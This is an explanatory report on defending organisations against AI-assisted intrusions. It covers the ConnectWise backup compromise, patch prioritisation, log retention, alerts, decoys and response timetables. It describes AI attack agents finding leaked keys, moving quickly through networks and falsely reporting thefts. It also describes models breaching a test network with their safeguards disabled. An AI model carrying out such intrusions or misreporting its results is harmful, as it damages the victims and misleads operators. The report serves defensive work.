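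Microsoft advised ConnectWise's customers to save sign-in, audit and Graph logs before making changes, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that ConnectWise told them to do so promptly "while taking any urgent containment action". The two instructions conflict if an export takes hours and an intruder is still active. The firm can have one person start the export while another disables the application, since disabling it adds to the logs and erases nothing. The default log view shows only sign-ins by people, so whoever reads the logs has to open the view for application sign-ins.

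**Huntress advised ConnectWise's customers to disable the application rather than delete it.** A disabled application can't obtain new access, but investigators can still see its permissions and credentials. Microsoft normally allows recovery of a deleted application for 30 days, unless an intruder or a careless administrator deletes it permanently. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion* (2026) describes a new option, still in preview, that blocks permanent deletion for the first seven days. The firm would have had to turn it on before the attack.

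Disabling the application may not end the intruder's access immediately. ConnectWise warned that access tokens issued before the shutdown might keep working until they expired, so the firm should check the application's activity again later that day.

To remove credentials the intruder added, the firm has to check every application in the tenant, including those with no connection to the supplier. The search should start earlier than the supplier's first known date. Huntress told customers to look for credentials added since 13 October, two days before the main sweep, and ConnectWise suggested reviewing sign-ins as far back as 1 October if possible.

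Say the firm finds a new credential on its payroll export tool, created on Thursday night and valid for two years. An administrator records when it appeared and which identity created it, then removes it and checks whether anyone used it. If somebody signed in as the payroll tool on Friday, the administrator has to examine everything the tool could reach and any account it changed in the same way, and continue until there are no more altered identities to find.

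The firm looks for changes that could let an attacker back in, such as new administrators, new application owners and newly approved permissions. It also checks whether anyone has changed its sign-in policies or its federation trusts, which let another login system vouch for the firm's users. It checks mailboxes separately, because a forwarding rule can keep sending copies of an executive's mail to an outsider who no longer has access. A recent application review makes this much faster, because the firm can compare the tenant with a list of what should be there.

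The supplier can't do this work. ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, cautioned that its containment did not remove access that intruders might already have set up inside customers' tenants, according to Singh. ConnectWise also asked partners that sell through resellers to pass its clean-up guide to whoever administers each tenant, which suggests the instructions might not reach everyone who needs them. The firm should ask its IT provider who checked its tenant, when, and what they found.

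Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* recommends testing whether old tokens, added credentials and administrator roles still work, rather than relying on the supplier's statement. According to Help Net Security, Huntress cautioned that Microsoft does not record some kinds of data reads by applications. Even if the tests show that the intruder can no longer get in, the firm may therefore be unable to show that nobody read its mail on Friday.

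### Working without backups

Disabling the application also stops the firm's backups while an undiscovered intruder might still be able to delete files. Raissipour told Kovar that more than 2,300 ConnectWise partners were without the service during the shutdown. Existing archives survived, but Eurasia Review notes that customers had a gap between the last backup before the shutdown and the first one afterwards. No backup would contain a drawing that was created and then deleted during that gap.

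The firm can limit the loss by copying its current projects, contracts and accounts to storage that neither the backup application nor ordinary staff accounts can reach. This takes an afternoon but covers only what somebody remembers to copy. A second backup supplier would cover more but would also add another application with access to everything.

The firm should turn off the compromised application even though this stops its backups. It can't be certain which sign-ins are the supplier's and which are the intruder's, and a few days without backups usually do less harm than an intruder with access to every mailbox. The decision is harder if the firm has already lost files and needs to restore them. In the ConnectWise case, customers had no choice because the supplier had shut the service down.

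*ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026) quotes an estimate of 5 to 10 minutes to reconnect each tenant, so an IT provider with 50 clients would need roughly four to eight hours. ConnectWise's replacement application was registered under a different company name from the old SkyKick one, and Microsoft took a couple of extra days to confirm that the request was genuine.

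The firm should be just as careful, because an attacker could easily use a fake "reconnect your backup" message to get broad permissions from a worried administrator. The firm should confirm the application's identity through a contact it already has and compare the requested permissions with the old ones. Before relying on the service again, it should restore a few files, including one from before the attack and one from the first new backup.

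## Patching exposed systems and detecting intruders

The Cyber Centre's fourth measure is to patch internet-facing systems promptly and remove unneeded services. Its fifth is to keep security logs and monitor them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Most of the work is familiar, but it is hard to decide what to do first.

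### The order of work

The bulletin doesn't tell an administrator with 300 pending updates which to install first. A sensible sequence is to find everything that outsiders can reach, remove what nobody needs, fix the flaws that attackers already exploit, and then fix the rest.

Organisations have to find their exposed systems before they can patch them. In November the Cloud Security Alliance held an emergency session with more than 800 security chiefs, investigators and researchers, some of whom had already dealt with agentic attacks. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* summarises how the intruders got in. They used forgotten systems, systems that came with an acquired company, sign-up and password-reset pages, keys leaked in public code, and flaws in suppliers' products. A scan covers only the addresses it is given, so checking the bills for hosting and domain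 names can help find systems it missed. Each system needs an owner who can explain what it is for.

Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems makes a strong case for removing unneeded features and services in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so a small organisation's home-made booking system mostly faced routine scans. Agents are now cheap enough for attackers to use them to study that system closely. Roth therefore wants organisations to have a reason for keeping every plugin, feature and supplier connection. A service that looks unused may still have one user who needs it every March, so it is safer to put it behind the staff VPN (a private connection that requires a sign-in) and see whether anyone complains before shutting it down.

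Some equipment has no patch to install. Copeland stopped issuing fixes in March for its XWEB EVO controller for supermarket refrigeration. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, has published 14 flaws in the device. VulnCheck's decoys recorded the first attempt to exploit one of them an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the American national database, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). A shop that owns the controller can only take it off the public internet and plan to replace it.

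### About 1,400 urgent flaws, not 100,000

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 publicly numbered flaws for 2026 on 13 November, while another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. Both figures are more than double the 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. At that rate, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 urgent cases. Clubic reports that VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones this year, nearly the same number. The percentage probably comes from dividing that count by the total, so the match does not independently confirm it.

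Dividing the number of attacked flaws by the number of listed flaws is also questionable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, shows both counts but never divides one by the other. More organisations can now issue identification numbers for flaws, which raises the total listed without adding any attacks. Catalogues also date each entry by when they listed the flaw, so a 2026 entry may concern a much older one. Attackers still use old flaws. VulnCheck identified 127 flaws that attackers used this year to look for passwords and keys, and 43 per cent of them had identification numbers from before 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026).

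Counts limited to this year's flaws are much lower. Google had seen attackers exploit 141 of them by the end of August, or one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). CISA had put around 200 of this year's flaws on its list by November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

| Counted by | Exploited flaws | Share of flaws published | What the count covers |
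|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, to mid-November | 1,363 | 1.4% | Flaws added to its catalogue in 2026, apparently of any age |
| CISA, to mid-November | About 200 | 0.2% | Flaws numbered in 2026 that it lists as exploited |
| Google, to August | 141 | 0.23% | Flaws disclosed in 2026 that it saw attackers exploit |

At Google's rate, 100,000 flaws would yield about 230 urgent cases. But all three counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that attackers will first exploit later. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's median time from publication to first exploitation was 80 days, so attackers have not yet had time to exploit many of the flaws published this autumn.

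Flaw counts also leave out weak passwords, wrong settings and mistakes in an organisation's own software, which don't normally get a public number. An organisation could therefore patch every flaw on CISA's list and still have an open database. The NCSC argues that agentic frameworks mainly use weaknesses like these, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

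The figure of 1,400 is therefore a rough guide to the worldwide number, and each organisation runs only some of the affected products. It is still good evidence for ranking flaws, because on any of these counts more than 98 per cent of published flaws have no known attack. The total number of published flaws also overstates how many updates administrators have to install. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, only one of which had reported attacks, but it bundles many fixes into each update.

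### Setting deadlines

CISA dropped its fixed patching deadlines in June. It now wants organisations to start with exploited flaws and internet-facing machines instead of relying on severity scores alone, Clubic reports. The scores can be misleading. VulnCheck found that medium-severity flaws made up only 6 per cent of the flaws used to look for credentials, but 23 per cent of the recorded attempts. Some of these flaws let an outsider read a file, which may contain a database password, without running any code. A stolen password can still work after the flaw is patched, so the administrator should also replace any secrets the server held.

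Attackers can also be much faster than VulnCheck's median suggests. The security company Rapid7 examined 43 serious flaws that were newly exploited between July and September. Attackers began exploiting them an average of three days after disclosure, and 71 per cent of the exploitation Rapid7 tracked began within a week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). This selection probably favours fast cases, but patching deadlines need to be short enough to protect against them.

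An organisation has to set its own deadlines, and it could start with these and adjust them to its staff and systems:

| Flaw and system | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited, on an internet-facing system | Same day, or take the system offline | The NCSC's advice to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" |
| Exploited, on an internal system | Three days | The deadline CISA gave federal agencies in November for one exploited flaw |
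| No known attack, on an internet-facing system | One week | Rapid7's finding on the first week |
| Everything else | The next regular update | No sign of urgency |

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's own guidance, *Frontier artificial intelligence*, similarly suggests checking for patches daily, scheduling more frequent outages and testing patches for less time before installing them. Less testing means more broken services. Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, partly blamed recent outages at large companies on patches and configuration changes, according to International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). Before shortening its tests, an organisation should make sure it can quickly restore the previous version.

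A manager can judge whether a team is keeping up by asking how long the last ten urgent patches took to reach every affected machine. Reports that count only flaws found or patches approved don't include this time.

### The PHP emergency: patch, shut down or wait

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language used by an estimated seven in ten websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. News of the flaws had leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they could be fixed.

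ASPI's *An AI-found flaw knocks Australian sites offline* (2026) reports that the Australian security expert Troy Hunt advised operators to patch very quickly or go offline. New South Wales took down some government websites while it patched them. Canada's federal government did the same, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*.

Not every site needs the same treatment. Suppose a college has three PHP sites: a course catalogue, a portal holding documents from 9,000 applicants, and an alumni site that a contractor built in 2018.

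The catalogue holds nothing secret. The college can install the fix on a copy, check the main pages for half an hour, and switch to the copy. If something breaks, students go without course descriptions for an evening.

The portal should go offline until somebody has patched it and checked its logs for intruders who got in before the patch, because patching doesn't remove them. Taking it offline is harder if applications close at midnight, but extending the deadline by two days would still do less harm than having to tell 9,000 people that somebody has copied their passports.

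The alumni site may run a version of PHP too old to get a fix. The site should go offline until somebody rebuilds it.

Waiting to patch makes sense for a system that only staff inside the network can reach. It can also make sense to wait a few days if a web application firewall, which filters traffic to the site, blocks the attack. These filters can miss variations of the attack, though, and temporary rules tend to become permanent. Fastly, which sells such filters, recommends giving each temporary rule an owner and a review date.

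By 26 October attackers had exploited a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Some of the shutdowns may therefore not have prevented any attacks. Nobody could have known that on the first day, and fast patching may be one reason there were so few attacks. Operators who waited also saved little work, since they still had to install the fix.

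Canadians can expect more of these interruptions. In CityNews' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026), Prime Minister Mark Carney explains that governments sometimes suspend services during patching because they now have to act much faster. A public body can prepare by deciding which services it could suspend for a day and writing the suspension notice.

### Logs to keep, and for how long

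The FBI is more specific than the bulletin about which logs to keep. According to Legal 500, it recommends preserving Microsoft Entra sign-in and audit records, Microsoft Purview records of activity in mail and files, data from central monitoring systems, and any "previously configured" records from Microsoft Graph. The Graph records are available only if the organisation set up logging before the attack, because switching it on afterwards doesn't recover earlier activity.

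| Log | What it can show | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins by people and by applications | Who got in, when and from where | 12 months |
| Changes to accounts, credentials and permissions | What an intruder altered | 12 months |
| Activity in mail and files | What an intruder may have read | 12 months, or as long as the licence allows |
| Web servers, VPN and firewall | How an intruder got in | 6 months |
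| Security software on computers and servers | What an intruder ran | 6 months |

These periods are a judgement, not a Cyber Centre rule. Thirty days of logs would have been enough for a customer who investigated the ConnectWise attack promptly. But the flaw in Microsoft's monitoring service that exposed administrators' contact details went unnoticed for 109 days, so even a 90-day log would not have covered its beginning. Sign-in and change records take up little space and are the most useful in an investigation, so they are the best to keep for a full year. Cloud services often delete them much sooner unless the customer exports them.

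The logs also need protection. The Cyber Centre warns that agentic AI can erase evidence of an intrusion, so organisations should keep copies of their logs where their ordinary administrators can't alter them. Logging systems can also slow down or fail during a burst of automated traffic, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's briefing. A team can test this by sending a large amount of harmless traffic to a website overnight, then checking whether every request appears in the log.

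### Events worth an alert

Few organisations have anyone to read logs all day, so most need alerts for a small number of events.

The Storm-0940 attacks showed that successful sign-ins deserve more attention than failed ones. Useful alerts would cover an administrator signing in from a hosting company's network, a successful sign-in after a run of failures, and sign-ins to several accounts from one IP address.

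Alerts should cover new application credentials, new administrator roles, mailbox rules that forward messages outside the organisation, changes to the sign-in policy, and anyone turning off a log or security program. In a small organisation, somebody can then phone the person who supposedly made the change.

VulnCheck recommends an alert for requests that try to read files outside the folders a website is meant to share. Its researcher Patrick Garrity considers even one such request worth investigating because legitimate visitors rarely send them.

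The FBI reports that AI agents in one or more attacks listed the Windows computers that did not have CrowdStrike's security software, and that such software blocked several attempts to move on to the servers that control a network's accounts. Together, these findings are a good reason to install it on every machine, particularly old servers that staff are reluctant to change. Microsoft advises running it on every internet-facing server and setting it to block attacks rather than only report them, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

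### Why agent attacks are noisy, and what decoys add

ARTEX's agents work in parallel and try one method after another. When an agent gets in, the framework immediately sends more agents to start the next stage. By default, it does not disguise this activity. This produces short bursts of odd traffic from a single source, which Microsoft considers the most reliable sign of ARTEX, according to @IT. In one case the FBI describes, agents sent more than 500 requests to guess the names of a website's hidden folders.

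According to Help Net Security, the NCSC says such tools "trade stealth for speed". The FBI warns that their traffic may set off alerts, but that the attack can succeed before anyone coordinates a response. Roth similarly says that an alert can arrive within seconds, while the decision to shut down a production system takes an hour.

Automatic limits can slow the agents while people decide. Microsoft recommends capping how many requests one client can send in a short time. But attackers can change their internet address, so the NCSC also advises limits for each account, session and access key. A cap that suits ordinary visitors may block a partner whose software legitimately sends hundreds of requests, so site owners should check past traffic before setting one.

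Decoys exploit the agents' habit of trying everything. A honeypot is a fake system, and a honeytoken is a fake password or key left where only an intruder would look. Anyone who uses either sets off an alert. A tarpit answers very slowly to waste the agent's time. Microsoft also describes a "fake win", planted evidence of success that gets the agent to stop. This could work well, because Check Point found agents reporting thefts that had never happened.

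Microsoft says decoys reduced attack traffic and detected intruders accurately. It sells a decoy product, so it has an interest in that finding, but Amazon's decoys also attracted ARTEX agents for a month. Ireland's cyber security agency expects the agents to interact with decoys because the agents put speed ahead of stealth.

A small organisation can start with one honeytoken, such as a false administrator password in a file called "old server notes". The token must not give access to anything real. Somebody should use it once a year without warning and time how long a colleague takes to respond.

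Decoys would probably not have detected the ConnectWise sweep. Those intruders already had a working credential and a list of customers, so they had no reason to pick up a fake credential.

### Whether attacks will become quieter

The Cyber Centre considers it "likely" that attacks using AI will become more targeted and harder to detect. One good reason to agree is that ARTEX is noisy partly because of its default settings. An operator can tell it to work more slowly or can write a slower version, and more than 130 variants already exist. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may have stealth built in.

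Better models should also make fewer failed attempts, because a model that can find the right path has less need to try wrong ones. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, recently built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

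The test did not measure stealth, though. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The testers had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an attacker using the public versions would face an extra obstacle.

Many attackers also have little reason to avoid detection. A thief who collects passwords from thousands of careless organisations gains more from speed than from stealth, and loses almost nothing if one of them detects the theft. Stealth also usually slows an attack. If an agent waits an hour between attempts to avoid an alert, defenders regain some of the time they lost to automation.

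The forecast is therefore more convincing for espionage groups that want to stay inside a particular organisation than for criminals who attack whatever they find. Both kinds of attack could increase at once, and the average would then describe neither well.

An intruder can avoid sending bursts of traffic, but still has to sign in somewhere, and usually has to add a credential or change a permission to keep access. If money is short, alerts for these events are a better long-term investment than a product that detects only ARTEX's current behaviour.

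### AI tools for defenders

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies offer no figures to support their advice to use AI for defence.

The best evidence is for using AI to find flaws. In Britain, a pilot of Project DROMOS, which uses advanced AI models to search government code, found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Somebody still has to check whether each one is a real flaw.

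Microsoft has shipped more than 5,100 security fixes this year, compared with around 100 a month last year, and Hackaday credits AI tools for the volume of bugs both found and fixed. Microsoft has thousands of engineers, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that when VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, it counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the programs' maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed, although some of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to act on.

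That backlog is a risk because attackers can search the same code. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for signing in to servers remotely, has repeatedly seen a second researcher independently discover a flaw that AI had already found. It now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up. Attackers also learn where to look when a flaw is published. Google reports that an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and that attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure.

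VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1 per cent of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Its researcher concluded that, for now, AI is more useful for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

False alarms use up the time that AI is supposed to save. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, ended its rewards for bug reports in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming the team. According to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), fake attack code written by AI is now common for prominent flaws. A notice that "exploit code is available" may therefore refer to code that doesn't work, and a team should confirm that it does before asking staff to work through the weekend.

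Defenders also can't let agents act as freely as attackers do. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server, but a hospital can't accept a defensive agent that mistakenly shuts down its patient records. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's David Chismon recommends automating the lowest-risk actions first, which often means having the agent advise a person instead of changing a system. Chismon adds that researchers still need to find ways to prove that an action is low-risk.

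A small team could start by having an AI tool compare its list of systems with the flaws that attackers exploit, or group 200 related alerts into one. The team should record how long each task took before it used the tool, and check a sample of the results by hand for the first month. If the tool finds more problems but patches don't reach the servers any sooner, the team would do better to spend the money on someone to install them.

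## Preparing to respond within hours and to keep services running

The Cyber Centre's last three measures, on isolation, exercises, and separate systems and backups, apply when an intruder gets past the first five. Isolating something means cutting it off so that an intruder can't use it or move from it to something else.

### Who can shut off what

A mistaken lockout costs one clerk half a morning, while a mistaken shutdown of a clinic's booking system can cost hundreds of patients their appointments. Junior staff can therefore safely hold the authority for small steps, and a mid-sized organisation could divide it like this:

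| To isolate | What stops | Who can act without asking |
|---|---|---|
| A person's account | That person's work | Whoever is on duty |
| An application | Its task, such as nightly backups | Whoever is on duty, who then tells the application's owner |
| Part of the network | Everything that crosses the boundary | The senior technician on call |
| A service that the public needs | The service | A named executive or either of two deputies |

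Staff should not disable some accounts and applications alone. For example, if a hospital pharmacy's dispensing machine signs in with its own account, disabling that account could stop the machine from working. A short list of these exceptions, with the reason for each, is enough.

Analysts who have permission to act also need the technical rights to do so. Having to wake a manager to get the administrator role delays them as much as having to ask for approval. Many smaller organisations pay an outside company to watch for intruders at night, and the contract should specify which of these steps that company may take before phoning anyone.

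If an executive doesn't answer within ten minutes, perhaps because they are on a plane, authority should pass to the next person on the list. The list should be on paper and include phone numbers so that staff can call each other, because an intruder with access to the mail system could read emails about how to remove the intruder.

Staff also need to know that they won't get into trouble for a mistaken shutdown made in good faith. Eric Fourrier, chief executive of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, says that fear of blame leads people to hide mistakes, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 15 November. The same fear could make a night analyst wait for somebody senior before shutting down a system.

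### A timetable for a three-hour intrusion

Microsoft reported that some of Storm-0940's intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in three hours. Attackers could work that fast before ARTEX existed. The fastest ransomware case that the security company Barracuda (2026) observed in 2025 took three hours from breach to encryption.

Take a food distributor with 200 employees. An intruder starts testing its remote-access page, finds a working password after 50 minutes and signs in as a sales clerk. In another two hours and ten minutes, the intruder will have administrator rights. The distributor could allot its response like this:

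- **Alert, 15 minutes.** The record of the sign-in takes ten minutes to reach the monitoring system and set off an alert, and somebody opens it within five.
- **Triage, 20 minutes.** The analyst works out whether the alert is real by phoning the clerk, looking at where the sign-in came from and checking what the account has done since.
- **Decision, 5 minutes.** Whoever holds the authority says yes or no.
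- **Isolation, 10 minutes.** The analyst disables the account, ends its open sessions and confirms that it can no longer reach anything.

On a weekday afternoon, this finishes 80 minutes before the intruder would have gained administrator rights. The table compares this case with three versions of the same intrusion starting at 1 a.m. Times are in hours and minutes since the intrusion began.

| | Weekday afternoon | Night, analyst may act alone | Night, executive must approve | Night, nobody on call |
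|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert goes off | 1:00 | 1:00 | 1:00 | 1:00 |
| Somebody opens it | 1:05 | 1:15 | 1:15 | 6:30 |
| Triage ends | 1:25 | 1:45 | 1:45 | 6:50 |
| Decision | 1:30 | 1:50 | 3:15 | 6:55 |
| Account isolated | 1:40 | 2:00 | 3:25 | 7:05 |
| Compared with privileged access at 3:00 | 80 minutes before | 60 minutes before | 25 minutes after | 4 hours 5 minutes after |

Triage takes ten minutes longer at night because the clerk is asleep. When an executive has to approve, the analyst does the same work but also spends an hour and a half finding someone to give approval.

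A late response also has to cover more. Before the three-hour mark, disabling the clerk's account probably ends the intrusion. After that, the intruder may have created other administrator accounts or added credentials to applications, so the distributor has to check its whole tenant and may have to suspend its own administrators' accounts during the check.

An alert may also fail to wake the person on call. Between 30 September and 16 October, an intruder with the CyberStrikeAI framework used eight stolen Amazon cloud identities, in a case the security company Elastic later reconstructed. All 78 alerts were of low or medium severity and made sense only when grouped by source address, according to Cybersecurity360's *Intrusione CyberStrikeAI su AWS*. An organisation that phones staff only for high-severity alerts would not have called anyone. Because 65 of the alerts came on the first day,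 a rule that treats many minor alerts from one address as a serious one would have worked.

Even the afternoon timetable is too slow for some attacks, and the distributor's 50-minute response would have been too slow for two reported cases. In one that Google investigated, attackers went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes, Help Net Security reports. In the other, an intruder was querying an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft could detect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data*.

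### Five minutes and 44 hours

In a case Microsoft published on 5 November, an AI agent went from searching public code to taking data in five minutes. It found an application's secret on GitHub, used it to sign in to Entra ID, and took data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, where programs keep their passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) adds that a batch of requests failed because the agent used the wrong version of the interface, and that it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that this was one observed case, not an average.

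The victim had less than five minutes to respond before the theft started, because it couldn't see anyone searching GitHub and its first chance to notice was the sign-in. Nobody could have received an alert, understood it and disabled the application before the first data left. A later response might still have limited the loss.

A person could have stopped the attack only beforehand, by cancelling the secret. Thomas, in *Cinq minutes pour voler des données*, points out that the secret was still valid and that deleting a key from a file doesn't disable it. To test how well deletion hides a key, GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository. The agent, ARTEX, found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, including one that a developer had supposedly removed in the next revision. Whoever discovers a leaked key should therefore be able to cancel it without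 a meeting, and should do that before cleaning up the code.

People had far more time to respond to the intrusion at Barracuda. According to *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026), it began with a cloud key that Barracuda had given to a vendor and had not retired when the vendor finished its work. Somebody broke into the vendor's systems in October and apparently found the key there. The key was first used at 04:33 UTC on 1 November, just after half past midnight on a Sunday in Toronto.

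Within minutes the intruder was mapping what the key could reach, and used it to read other stored secrets. Over the next day, the intruder used those secrets to move from Barracuda's cloud accounts to a data analytics system, then to its source code and on to clusters of servers. Early on 2 November, the intruder spent almost four hours extracting more secrets from the system that builds the company's software. The last recorded activity was at 23:31 UTC that day. By then the intruder had touched about ten cloud accounts and planted a backdoor. The traces matched ARTEX. Kjoelen says the match shows how the attacker worked but does not identify them.

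Kjoelen gives 44 hours as the span of the attacker's activity, though the two timestamps are 43 hours apart. Some retellings wrongly give the figure as the time before Barracuda detected the intrusion.

A human decision during the attack could have stopped most of what happened at Barracuda, though acting became harder with every hour. At the start, disabling one unused key would have been enough. A few hours later, staff would also have had to replace every secret the key gave access to, and by Monday they were dealing with ten cloud accounts and a hidden way back in. A night analyst who is allowed to disable a vendor's key without asking can act before the problem grows.

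### When software should act without asking

Chris Betz, who heads security at Google Cloud, says the belief that human-led workflows would remain the norm no longer holds, because attackers now move through networks in minutes (Help Net Security, *Week in review*, 29 November 2026). The five-minute and seven-minute cases support him on the first response, since only software could have acted in time.

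Software also makes mistakes, and the harm they do depends mostly on what it switches off. Suppose an automatic rule acts 20 times a year, is right once, and takes half an hour to undo after each of the 19 mistakes, for a total of nine and a half hours a year. If the rule disables office workers' accounts, that much lost work is acceptable for stopping one real intruder, but if it disconnects an ambulance dispatch system, nobody can send an ambulance during those hours.

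Attackers can also set off automatic defences on purpose. For example, they could try to disrupt a hospital by triggering its own security software. Storm-0940's password spraying ran into locked accounts almost every time, and the locks that stopped those attempts may also have shut out the accounts' owners.

A time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken automatic response. Darktrace, which sells automatic response software, describes its product disabling a user's account for two hours after a suspicious mail rule appeared and a new authenticator app was registered. The company chose the example itself, but the idea is sound if somebody checks the account before the two hours are up. At 2 a.m. it would be safer to keep the account disabled until a person has reviewed it.

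In most organisations, software can immediately disable ordinary accounts and newly added application credentials. A person should decide whether to disable anything whose loss could hurt someone. Even in those cases, software can take a smaller step, such as blocking a contractor's remote connection while leaving pumps running, if operators have confirmed that the pumps don't depend on the connection.

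How quickly someone can decide to shut down a system depends on what happens once it is off. The European Commission shut down its human resources platform and a medical reimbursement system because of an attack with ARTEX, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. Staff can usually wait for a reimbursement, but a hospital ward can't go without its medication records, so the hospital needs printed copies before anyone can responsibly shut down the records system.

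### Practising for an incident that lasts hours

Most exercises can start as a discussion around a table, which can reveal that two people both think they are in charge. A discussion can't test whether the on-call phone rings, so the organiser can also run the timetable on a test account, at a time nobody else knows, and record the minute each step ends.

Triage deserves as much practice as the decision to disconnect a service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ConnectWise began investigating on 15 October but did not discover the unauthorised access to its applications until 17 October, the day it cut off Cloud Backup. If those dates are right, most of the delay came from working out what was happening, and quicker approval would have saved little time.

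Later exercises can take away something the team relies on, such as the executive, the mail system or the outside response firm. In a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, most reported dramatic increases in breaches in October. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June, according to *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). An organisation should ask whether its contract with a response firm guarantees help within a set number of hours, and practise getting through the first day without outside help. Barracuda advises small businesses to write down whom they will call, because working that out during an incident takes up the first day.

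Teams should also rehearse a slow attack. Amazon described AI agents that spent nearly a full day failing to break into a university's servers before they found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application. In such an exercise, teams would have to make the hard decision of whether to take the application offline after a day of failed attempts, when similar activity on most days does not lead to a breach.

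A call-out test every three months and a full exercise once a year would be reasonable for a mid-sized organisation. Public Safety Canada's *Critical Infrastructure* lists national exercises and site assessments for operators of essential services. Anyone checking whether an organisation has followed this advice should ask for the times recorded in the last exercise and one change made as a result.

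### Separate systems and protected backups

Sometimes an organization can respond only after the damage is done. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN that AI agents had stolen a customer's data and encrypted its entire file system in 14 minutes. The company didn't notice for about four and a half hours. IBTimes UK's *Living on Borrowed Time* notes that nobody has independently verified the account. If it is accurate, people couldn't have acted in time, and the company's recovery depended on having copies of its files that the agents couldn't reach.

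Separating systems limits what an intruder can reach. An important system should have its own part of the network, its own administrator accounts and a short list of permitted connections. An organization can test this by trying to open the backup server, the payroll database and the building's heating controls from an ordinary office computer. If a connection works, there should be a reason to allow it. Shared logins are easy to miss, and a firewall between two networks achieves little if one administrator password opens both.

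Backups need the strictest separation because a criminal who wants a ransom has good reason to destroy them first. Nobody on the network can reach an offline copy, such as a disconnected drive, but a firm that connects the drive once a week can lose a week's work. An immutable copy stays online, and nobody, including administrators, can change or delete it for a set period. It can be much more recent, but it depends on the storage provider having built that protection properly. A firm that can't accept losing a week's work needs both.

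Backup software can itself give attackers a way in. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit new Acronis backup plugin vulnerability (CVE-2026-87887)* (2026), attackers have exploited a flaw in Acronis's backup add-ons for web-hosting control panels. The flaw let outsiders read sensitive information without signing in. One version had no fix, so customers using it had to go back to an older one. Acronis tells customers to look for unexpected changes to their backup plans and for unknown commands set to run before or after a backup.

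Older backups also matter. The intruder in the Elastic case went quiet for 14 days and then returned. By then, a company with only two weeks of backups would have had no copy from before the break-in, and all its copies might have contained the intruder's changes. Keeping one copy a month for a year would solve this.

### How to test a restoration

A success message from the backup software shows that it copied something. A proper test shows that people can work from the copy.

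1. Choose a system and write down how long the organisation can manage without it and how much recent data it can afford to lose.
2. Set up clean equipment on a separate network, and assume that the usual login system is gone.
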